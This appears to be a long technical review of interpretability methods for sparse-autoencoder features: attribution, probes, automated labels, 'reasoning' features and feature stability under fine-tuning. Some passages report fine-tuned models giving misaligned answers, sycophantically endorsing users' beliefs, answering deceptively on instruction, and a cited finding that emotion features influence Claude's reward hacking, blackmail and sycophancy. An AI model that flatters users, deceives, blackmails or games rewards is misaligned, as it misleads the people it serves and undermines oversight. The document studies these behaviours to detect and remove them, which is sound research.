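The medical vocabulary feature is three times as active as the hostility feature, so it ranks first by activity. But it hardly affects the answer, so its attribution is about an eighth of the hostility feature's, and it ranks below hostility by that measure.

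The violent fiction feature has the steepest gradient, and adding it would probably make the answer more hostile. But it did not contribute to this answer, because its activation was no higher than usual. Dupre la Tour and Mossing prefer attribution over the gradient alone because it distinguishes features that did cause an answer from those that only could. For the same reason, they compute attribution on answers the model wrote itself rather than on text from elsewhere.

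The caution feature gets a high score because it is unusually low and raising it to its average would make the hostile answer less likely. Attribution can therefore find protective features, such as the assistant feature that OpenAI identified, if they are lower on these prompts than on the prompts used for the average. If fine-tuning has lowered a feature on all prompts and the average comes from the fine-tuned model, this difference disappears and the feature no longer gets a high score.

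The next step is to average the attribution over the tokens of the prompt and subtract the same quantity for the good answer. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on its tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. With $g'_t$ for the gradient of the loss on the good answer, the difference at each token is

$$-\big((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

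A feature that makes the model write in English may strongly affect both answers, but its gradients on them are about equal and cancel. If the hostility feature's gradient is 0.3 on the good answer, its attribution there is −0.6, and the difference between its attributions on the two answers is 1.6. The researchers average these differences over many pairs and keep the 100 features with the highest scores.

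The formula uses the reading along a feature's direction, not the strength the SAE assigns to the feature. The two can differ considerably, as the example of two overlapping directions in the first section showed. The formula can therefore attribute to an inactive feature the activity of features whose directions overlap with its own.

### When the linear estimate fails

The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's current value and its average. It fails badly where the output curve is nearly flat, as in the biography section's example of a classifier that was almost certain. Integrated gradients reduce the error but take more computation.

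Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out where the error comes from. If an edit changes an activation by $\delta$, the first term that the linear estimate omits is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. They found that most of this curvature comes from the rest of the network, whose contribution was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting only for the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

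One additional backward pass is enough to compute the missing term, and its size relative to the linear estimate $\hat\Delta$ gives a warning score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

If the score is far below 1, the estimate is probably sound. At 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example from the biography section, the score is about 2. Adding the missing term raises the estimate from 0.07 to 0.21, but the true effect is 0.675. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.65. Zhang and Wang recommend this five-step correction only for components with a high warning score. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the error by up to 82 per cent. Zhang and Wang leave the extra curvature that an SAE's encoder can introduce to later work.

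Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the uncorrected formula. Their prompts probably help, since a model that sometimes answers well and sometimes badly is less likely to be on a plateau. They also steer with each selected feature, which identifies features whose effect the formula overestimated, but not those it underestimated and so left out.

### Two case studies

The first experiment used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and ranked the features. Many of the top features promoted words that fit the misaligned behaviour. The word closest to the first feature's direction was "outrage". For the second feature it was "murdering", and for the fourth it was "fraudulent".

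They then steered the misaligned model away from each of the 100 features and a separate, aligned model towards each one, and GPT-5 graded the answers. They repeated this with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. The features chosen by attribution included more that could reduce or cause misalignment, and their average effect was larger in both directions. The results appear in charts without counts, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

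The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. As before, attribution on 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable answers found more features that could steer the behaviour in either direction, and the average effect was larger.

Attribution uses answers that someone has already sorted into good and bad, while ranking by activation differences uses a second model, so some of attribution's advantage may come from the sorting and not from the gradients. For someone investigating a deployed model, sorted answers may be easier to get than a well-behaved copy of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many unrelated features. But attribution needs a known behaviour that appears only some of the time, because a model that always gives the bad answer provides no good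 answers to pair with the bad ones.

### One feature behind two behaviours

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both experiments. It also had the strongest effect when the researchers steered the aligned models towards bad behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since the aligned model in that experiment showed no misalignment before steering.

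Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The words it promotes include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "embrace". In web text, it is most active on long, often emotionally charged political arguments. Steering with it produces aggressive answers with violent or extreme rhetoric. It appears to be different from the toxic persona feature, which was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters.

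The two behaviours may share a cause that isn't obvious from their descriptions. Recommending a crime and telling a user that a dubious belief is brilliant could both result from a tendency to exaggerate. The attribution ranking supports this, because it is based on answers that the models gave without steering. Similarly, Anthropic researchers reported in Transformer Circuits Thread that representations of emotion concepts in Claude influence its rates of reward hacking, blackmail and sycophancy.

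The other interpretation is that a hard push along the direction disturbs many properties at once. If two directions have a dot product of 0.6, a push of 10 along the first is also a push of 6 along the second. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering with a feature that has many close neighbours in the dictionary also activates those neighbours. If they promote the same behaviour, a smaller push is enough to produce it. A feature can therefore have the largest effect in a steering test because of its neighbours.

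Random features are a weak control for testing whether an effect is specific to the chosen feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mark the typical range of random steering effects on their charts. This comparison shows that the chosen feature has a larger effect than an arbitrary disturbance, but not whether a related feature, such as one for anger or urgency, would have a similar effect.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives a case in which the choice of control matters. The researchers steered two models with a vector for a particular task and with control vectors of the same length. In Llama, the task's vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, and the controls ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the task's vector scored 0.544, lower than three control vectors with some structure of their own, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. The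 effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task's vector if the only control had been a random direction, which scored 0.175.

The attribution ranking is also inconclusive, because a reading along the provocative direction includes the activity of any overlapping features. Both measures could overstate the same feature for this reason. The feature probably contributes to both behaviours, but the evidence fits a broad rhetorical style at least as well as a specific mechanism. One could test this by switching the feature off, using the activation strengths the SAE assigns it, and checking whether both behaviours decline while the model can still write a forceful political speech. The distinction matters for removal because suppressing a broad stylistic direction is likely to affect legitimate writing too.

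### What correlations leave undetermined

Attribution needs access to the model's gradients. Many other methods score and choose features using only activations and behaviour, by calculating correlations, comparing group averages or training a linear classifier. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that these scores do not in general determine what an intervention will do.

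Suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and the outputs 2 and 6. The model might compute $2x_1$, $2x_1 + 5x_2$ or $2x_1 - 5x_2$. All three formulas fit both prompts exactly, so any correlation measured or classifier trained on these data would be the same under each. If we add one unit to the second coordinate, the output stays the same under the first formula, rises by 5 under the second and falls by 5 under the third.

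The general proof does the same with any model response $F$. It takes a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to all the differences between the observed activations and defines

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

where $x_1$ is one of the observed activations. The added term is zero on all the observed data, so no score can distinguish $F_\zeta$ from $F$. But it changes the effect of an edit that leaves the observed range, and by choosing $\zeta$ one can give that effect any size and either sign. The response along directions that the data never vary is unconstrained.

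This particular problem would disappear if the prompts were varied enough for the activations to vary in every direction. Guo and colleagues divide their test prompts by task, answer and length into groups of at most eleven. The activations from eleven prompts can differ along at most ten directions, but each activation has thousands of entries, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lies outside those directions. The theorem is therefore a serious concern for a study with a few dozen prompts, and less relevant to one with millions of varied texts.

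Even with unlimited data, a feature can correlate with the output without affecting it. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value and the output is set equal to the second. A regression of the output on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate alone does nothing. This is the usual situation in a language model, where many features rise and fall together.

Gradient estimates can also be wrong. In another of Guo and colleagues' examples, the activation $x$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the output is $x^2/4$. Setting $x$ to zero changes the average output by −0.5, since half of the outputs fall from 1 to 0 and the rest stay at 0. The regression estimate is also −0.5, but the gradient estimate is −1.

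Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming a country's main language. They switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. Where there was any change, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A regression on the feature's reading was correct in 17 to 35 per cent.

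The regression uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that is off there. The researchers count a prediction of zero as a disagreement, so those low figures do not mean that the regression is usually wrong about the direction. A regression that averages over the whole prompt rarely predicts zero, but its sign still differed from the gradient's in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

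For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned the answer "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical test called FDFI had ranked one feature first for this task, but switching that feature off raised the probability only to 0.353. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

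The advantage of gradients shrinks as the intervention grows. The next table shows how often, across 28 combinations of model and task, each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest steering effect per unit of push. Random choice would pick that feature in about three of the 28.

| Size of the steering push | Gradient attribution | FDFI | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the reading | 28 | 4 | 2 |
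| The feature's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At five times the maximum, the actual effect differed from the linear estimate by more than half for most of the features FDFI had selected. Steering experiments often use large pushes, so attribution is better suited to predicting the effect of ablation than to finding the feature that will steer best. Attribution is useful for making a shortlist, but researchers still have to test the intervention at the strength they intend to use.

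Choosing whole sets of features gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues used each method to select up to ten features per task, then switched them off on prompts that hadn't been used to fit the attribution scores. The attribution sets had a larger effect than the correlation sets in all 28 combinations and than the FDFI sets in 23 of them, but the average advantage over FDFI was uncertain enough that it could be zero. A larger effect on an answer's probability also doesn't necessarily mean a better repair, because switching off a feature that supports the right answer has a large effect too.

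### Readable signals that do not drive the answer

A probe, or classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how steep the gradient of the model's answer was along that direction. Only 12 features were in the top hundred of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

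They ablated 16 features at a time from several lists. The table shows how often the model's answer changed and how far the probe's output moved relative to its original value.

| Features ablated | Answers changed (%) | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High on both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6 | 0.40 |
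| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Larger sets of features that were high on both rankings changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. The features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's output three times as far as these did, but changed half as many answers.

The fourth row of the table complicates the claim in the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose those features using the probe, without any gradient, but weighted each feature's direction by how active the feature was. This list changed more answers than any other, so the probe was a good guide once they included activity. Gradients alone did poorly, perhaps because a feature with a steep gradient may be barely active, which is why violent fiction scores zero in the invented example. Tiwari and colleagues did not test the product of gradient and activity, which the attribution formula uses.

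Removing the features changed which word the model chose but did not make it more honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", while accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* reports an even wider gap between predicting errors and repairing them. The researchers looked for SAE features that predict when two small Gemma 3 models will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. The features predicted errors moderately well, but many also tracked the letter of the correct option, the wording of the prompt or the topic, so they could predict errors without causing them. The researchers screened out the features most affected by these artifacts, then selected 55 whose directions pointed towards or away from the right answer and changed them one at a time.

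When the researchers intervened on their selected features in the question or the options, they corrected 0.189 per cent of wrong answers, against 0.058 per cent with random features. The difference is statistically clear but of little practical use. The direction of a feature's effect was also unstable when they reordered the options or reworded the prompt without changing the meaning. Of the features from an existing error-detection method, 95.5 per cent failed the artifact test. Intervening on that method's features at the final token shifted the model's preferences about ten times as far as intervening on the researchers' own features, but did not correct detectably more answers. A feature that tracks formatting can therefore have a large effect on the output.

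*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues generally for combining a probe with a steering test, since a signal that can be read from the activations may have no influence on the model's choices. But the combination can mislead about what the model normally does. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes language models that take audio input and underuse tone of voice. A probe can recover the tone from a late layer, but the answers express only part of it. Strengthening the signal at that layer shifted the answers accordingly, so tone passes both tests even though the unedited model gives it too little weight.

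## Tests of feature labels, and the case of "reasoning" features

Attribution and ablation can show that a feature affects an answer, but not whether it carries an unwanted cue or part of the task. Researchers rely on the feature's label to decide that. Marks and colleagues labelled 67 features by hand in the biography experiment. A dictionary can have millions of features, so language models now write most labels, and other language models score them.

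### Writing and scoring a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical labelling pipeline. They run a model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. They then give Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short passages for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and ask for a concise description. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

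Another model then uses the label to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The table lists five versions of this test. The last column gives the rank correlation between each version's scores and people's ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | What the label has to help with | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicting the feature's strength on every token | 0.60 |
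| Detection | Deciding whether a passage activates the feature at all | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Deciding whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Making activating passages easier for a language model to predict | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Finding activating passages by their similarity to the label | 0.32 |

Simulation is the oldest method and costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score because each has different weaknesses. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers, but is labeled "the word bank". The label will do well on fuzzing, since the marked token in the activating passages is always "bank". It will do worse on detection if the test includes passages about financial banks.

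### What the scores miss

Many labels are based only on the passages where a feature activates most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels are concise and fit those passages well, but predict weaker activations poorly. Labels based on the whole range of activations cover more cases but can become too vague to be useful. Scoring a label only on the strongest passages cannot reveal how poorly it predicts weaker activations. This matters for removal because ablation changes the activation wherever the feature is on, including the weak cases nobody examined.

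The inactive passages can also be too easy. If they come from random text, few will mention a bank of any kind, and the river feature's label will get a good detection score after all. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, therefore have a language model write two sets of prompts for each label: some that fit it and some that fall just outside it. If $A$ is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and $B$ the share of near misses that do not, the score is

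$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

Suppose a feature responds to all words about women but has the label "the pronoun she". Every prompt that fits the label activates it, so $A = 1$, but most near misses, such as "her" or "actress", also activate it. If $B = 0.2$, the score is only 0.33.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss a failure called feature absorption. According to *DECODE* (2026), a feature may appear to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature activates instead. For instance, a feature for words beginning with "s" might be off for "short" because that word has its own feature. Ablating the general feature would then leave the concept in place for the exceptions.

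A high score may also have little to do with the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. In tests of 500 GPT-2 features, activating passages had an average of 1.9 marked tokens, while inactive passages had 3.6. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number that inactive passages received, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (chance is 0.5). The language models that read the labels scored 0.838.

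Removing the cue did not change the score of the one model Chen retested, so there is no sign that those models were counting marks. In a separate test on passages cut from ordinary text, the scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it received the right label and 0.013 when it received another feature's label, so the labels do contain information. Chen argues that a score is evidence for a label only if it beats the score of every rule that ignores the label, and the score with a shuffled label does not. Chen does not show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong.

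A good average score is weak evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to experiments in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised models scored about as well as SAEs trained on real ones.

### What activates a feature and what it promotes

All five scores test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the text that activates it. For such cases they propose a sixth score. A language model estimates how probable the label is given text that the model being studied wrote with the feature strengthened, and again given text it wrote normally. The score is the average increase in probability when the feature is strengthened. This score had a slight negative correlation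 with fuzzing, so some features with poor labels by the usual tests have clear effects on the output.

Liu and colleagues give every feature separate input and output labels and describe how the two are related. Their example is a feature that responds to "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely". Among the features with reliable labels of both kinds, 70.7 per cent had different input and output meanings. Anyone planning an ablation needs both labels, because the input label predicts which texts the edit will affect and the output label predicts how the answers will change.

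An SAE's weights can provide some of this information without any example texts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat each feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector $w_{\text{enc}}$ determines what the feature responds to, and the decoder vector $w_{\text{dec}}$ is what it adds to the activation. Comparing each with the model's vocabulary gives two lists, with one number per token:

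$$\ell_{\text{in}} = W_E\, w_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(w_{\text{dec}})$$

$W_E$ contains the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and $W_U$ contains the vectors the model uses to choose the next token. "Norm" is the rescaling applied before that choice. The tokens with the highest values in $\ell_{\text{in}}$ tend to switch the feature on, and those with the highest values in $\ell_{\text{out}}$ are the ones the feature promotes.

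By this method, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of words, although the share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last. To check the lists of promoted words, they ablated features that had a coherent group and measured how much the score of each feature's top word changed. The change was larger than for a similar feature without a coherent group in 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the layer.

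Many of the other features may work through attention. A feature can change which earlier tokens a position takes information from, or how much information later positions take from it, without promoting any recognisable word. A label based on words would miss this role. In the median comparison, ablating features identified from the weights as attention specialists changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as ablating matched features. This method covers only the next layer's attention, so it only partly describes what a feature does.

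Measured effects also depend on the prompts. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied ten features in GPT-2 small that each respond when a particular person is about to receive something, as in "John gave a drink to". Rewording the sentences barely changed the features' activity, but the average effect of ablating one on the model's raw token scores fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The most selective features also tended to have the smallest effects ($r = -0.56$), though with only ten features, chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in ten.

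### Features that seem to represent reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Several research groups compared activations on such text with activations on other text and interpreted the features that differed most as representing reasoning. But written reasoning has a recognisable style, with frequent phrases such as "wait" and "let's consider". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether the features respond to the reasoning or only to the style.

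They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on ordinary text that contains phrases common in reasoning, and stays active on reworded reasoning.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 texts from each of three collections: solutions to hard mathematics problems, answers to general questions with the reasoning written out, and The Pile, which supplied the non-reasoning text. They recorded each feature's peak strength in each text and calculated

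$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the average peaks and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. This measure is known as Cohen's $d$, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ and repeated the search in 22 configurations, which combined six open models with different layers and reasoning collections.

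Mathematics solutions differ from web text in subject as well as in reasoning, so some candidates may respond to mathematics rather than to reasoning. Comparing reasoned and direct answers to the same questions would probably have produced a better set of candidates.

#### Adding a few words to ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it activated most strongly and inserted a few of them into text from The Pile. They tried several versions, adding three single tokens, two pairs, one group of three, or tokens along with the words that usually precede them. They then recalculated $d$, this time between the altered and original texts, and classified each feature by its largest effect in any version.

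Depending on the configuration, 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates became significantly more active. The table gives totals across the 14 configurations in the main results, which have 1,400 candidates in all.

| Effect of the added tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 |

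The headline range includes small effects, and choosing the largest of several results pushes the numbers up. If only large effects count, the range is 23 to 66 per cent. That is still a serious problem for the "reasoning" label, because a few words in an unrelated web page should not have a large effect on a feature that tracks reasoning.

#### Searching for counterexamples

The remaining features did not respond to a few added tokens, so they might have been tracking something deeper than individual tokens. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of them in each configuration, 248 in total. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's strongest tokens and passages, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning text that contained the pattern, and rewrote the original reasoning to remove the pattern but keep the meaning.

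The thresholds depend on the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. If that maximum is 20, a non-reasoning text counts as a counterexample when it activates the feature above 10, and a rewritten piece of reasoning counts when its activation is below 1. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "I need to figure out". Others responded to a formal textbook style, with phrases like "We are given".

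This is a severe test, since three counterexamples of each kind show that a label has exceptions but not how common they are. The main results also include no positive control, such as a feature that everyone agrees tracks French, so it is hard to know how many well-labelled features would pass ten rounds of deliberate attempts to find counterexamples. The result of "none out of 248" is therefore weaker evidence against the labels than it seems. Even so, text without any reasoning drove these features to more than half of their highest activation, which is hard to reconcile with the label.

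Ma and colleagues also strengthened three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B and measured its accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. They describe the effects of steering as minimal, but the first two drops are large. The drops are little evidence for or against the labels, because steering at twice each feature's maximum strength could have damaged the answers for many reasons.

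The study shows that comparing two collections of text is not enough to justify a label for a broad behaviour. If a feature labelled "flattery" only detects "great question", for example, ablating it may leave the flattery intact. The same comparison can be good enough for a narrow cue, since a feature that only detects asterisks is what someone needs to stop a reward model from favouring bold text. The study does not show that models lack internal representations of reasoning. These may be spread over many features, or a feature may respond partly to reasoning and partly to style.

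### Why sparsity favours a simple cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this mistake. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that is always present, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions. All the directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains them all, so any loss comes from the pressure to be sparse.

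With the usual penalty, $\lambda$ times the total strength, the best strength for each direction depends only on the reading $x_i$ along it:

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\big(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big)$$

Each reading shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any reading smaller than that becomes zero. Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so that the cue and the varying part are about equally strong and each reading shrinks by 0.2. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8, which preserves 64 per cent of its squared length. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, a typical reading is only 0.1, so most become zero and about 1 per cent of the varying part's squared length remains. If it is spread over four directions, half remains.

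Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

which shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ strongest features. If $K$ stays fixed, the share of the varying part that these features can capture approaches zero as $k$ increases.

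The proof doesn't model training or allow for the possibility that a real SAE learns a separate feature for each common way of reasoning, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments. The proof applies to any broad behaviour that tends to come with a stock phrase, not only to reasoning. The part of the behaviour that the features fail to capture ends up in the reconstruction error. Careful ablation leaves this error unchanged, so removing the feature for the phrase could leave most of the behaviour intact.

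### Steering at more than one strength

A single steering test can make a label look more accurate than it is. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) recommend testing a feature at several strengths, alone and together with related features, and comparing the results with those from random directions. They argue that a label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly describes when the feature is active, which may differ from what it causes.

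One of their examples is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was strongest on replies such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". When they asked the model questions like "Are you sentient?", 87.5 per cent of its normal answers contained disclaimers. When they strengthened the feature, the rate fell to 34.4 per cent, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. If the feature caused disclaimers, strengthening it should have produced at least as many. But only 12 of the 96 answers with the feature strengthened passed a test for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 normal ones, so some of the drop may be due to a general decline in the quality of the text.

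A Gemma-2-2B feature with a similar label, #3997, is a cleaner case than the previous example, which contradicted its label but had damaged text. Weakening #3997 reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent of answers and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent, while the answers stayed about as varied as before. The label correctly predicted the drop in disclaimers but not the switch to "we", so it was incomplete.

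Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how often this happens. They screened 50 Qwen features and found no further convincing case, partly because Qwen's text had already deteriorated at the strengths needed to change its style. Their pushes were also a quarter to a third as long as a typical activation, so the results may not carry over to ablation.

In their tests, suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength sometimes filled the text with meaningless codes, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions disturbed the activations by about the same amount. Checking each feature separately would not have revealed the damage, which matters to anyone who plans to remove a whole list of features.

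### Checking a label before removing the feature

Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating passages, moderate if the label also predicts activity on unseen text, and stronger if the label also holds up against near misses and counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Removing a feature requires further evidence, because Guo and colleagues proved that even a perfect account of when a feature is active does not determine what an edit will do. For example, if a developer wanted to remove Gemma's disclaimers by switching off #3997, knowing exactly when that feature is active would not be enough to predict the result.

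The developer should begin by looking at examples from across the feature's range of activation strengths. The current label is based on the strongest activations among Gemma's answers to questions about itself. Passages from ordinary text, including some where the feature is only weakly active, might show that it also responds to people expressing opinions. Ablating the feature would then affect those passages too.

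The next test of the label uses counterexamples. The feature should stay off when a person writes "I have no strong feelings either way", or when a newspaper discusses whether machines have emotions. It should activate on an unusual disclaimer, such as "software like me has no inner life". If it doesn't, it probably detects stock phrases, and Gemma could still make disclaimers in other words after the feature is removed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the same label to two other features, so the label doesn't distinguish #3997 from them.

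An output test should use the edit the developer plans to make. The steering results suggest that #3997 contributes to disclaimers, but also that weakening it makes the model write as "we". Setting the feature to zero is a different edit and needs its own test, on reworded questions and on tasks unrelated to disclaimers. Removing all three features that share the label may be riskier than removing #3997 alone. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three at the strongest setting, 44.4 per cent of answers to unrelated requests broke down, compared with none when they suppressed only #3997 at the same setting.

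The developer must run all of these checks on the model they intend to edit. The SAE was trained on the base version of Gemma, but the label comes from the chat version's answers, so the check is partly complete for the chat version. After any further fine-tuning, the developer must repeat the examples and the output test, because a feature's meaning can change.

None of these tests can show whether disclaimers are unwanted. A disclaimer in a soup recipe is useless, but one in reply to "Are you sentient?" may be what the company wants, and feature #3997 might contribute to both. If only the recipe disclaimers are unwanted, removing the feature everywhere is the wrong edit, even if its label is accurate.

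## Whether features survive fine-tuning and retraining of the autoencoder

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse one. Wang and colleagues applied an SAE from the GPT-4o base model to fine-tuned chat models. Sun and colleagues applied SAEs from an ordinary Llama model to reward models, but the SAEs stopped fitting well after the tenth layer. Researchers who reuse an SAE assume that the old features can still reconstruct the new activations and that each feature still has the same meaning. A label such as "toxic persona" is also more credible if a second SAE, trained from scratch on the same model, would learn the same feature.

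### Four fine-tunings of one small model

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, took the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, which had already been fine-tuned, and further fine-tuned four copies, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), responding to harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, but tool calling had only 50.

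Chopra then ran held-out examples through the original and fine-tuned models and calculated two cosine similarities for each token, one between the models' activations and one between the feature strengths that the same unchanged SAE computes from those activations. The table shows the results at the end of training for a dictionary of 262,144 features.

| Task | Activations: layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | Features: layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
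|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The features at layer 22 look very different, even though the activations look almost unchanged. Much of the change came early. On MultiNLI, feature similarity there had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples.

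The contrast is partly due to the choice of measure. A cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees. Adding a perpendicular vector 29 per cent as long as an activation would turn it by that much. Wang and colleagues used a vector not much longer, at 40 per cent, to screen features in GPT-4o. Activations may also share a large common component, in which case even unrelated tokens would have a high cosine similarity. The main results do not include a comparison with unrelated tokens.

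Feature strengths, however, can exaggerate a small change. In these SAEs, a feature switches on only when its encoder value, the number the encoder computes for it, is above a learned threshold. Suppose four features have a threshold of 1 and encoder values of 1.1, and fine-tuning lowers two of the values to 0.9. The cosine similarity between the encoder values before and after fine-tuning is 0.995. But two features are now off, so the strengths go from (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1) to (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0), and their cosine similarity is 0.707.

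Chopra correctly argues that because the SAE was frozen, any change in its output reflects a change in the model, but that change may not matter. It could be the signal someone is looking for, as the rise in feature #10 was in GPT-4o. It could also be a threshold effect like the one above, or the feature could now respond to different text, so that its old label no longer applies. The similarity score doesn't distinguish between these three cases. Telling them apart requires repeating the previous section's checks on the fine-tuned model, but Chopra used labels written for the original model.

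Chopra also pushed the original activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them, and recorded which features switched on or off. After training on MultiNLI, four of the ten listed features at layer 22 related to computer code, which has nothing to do with the task.

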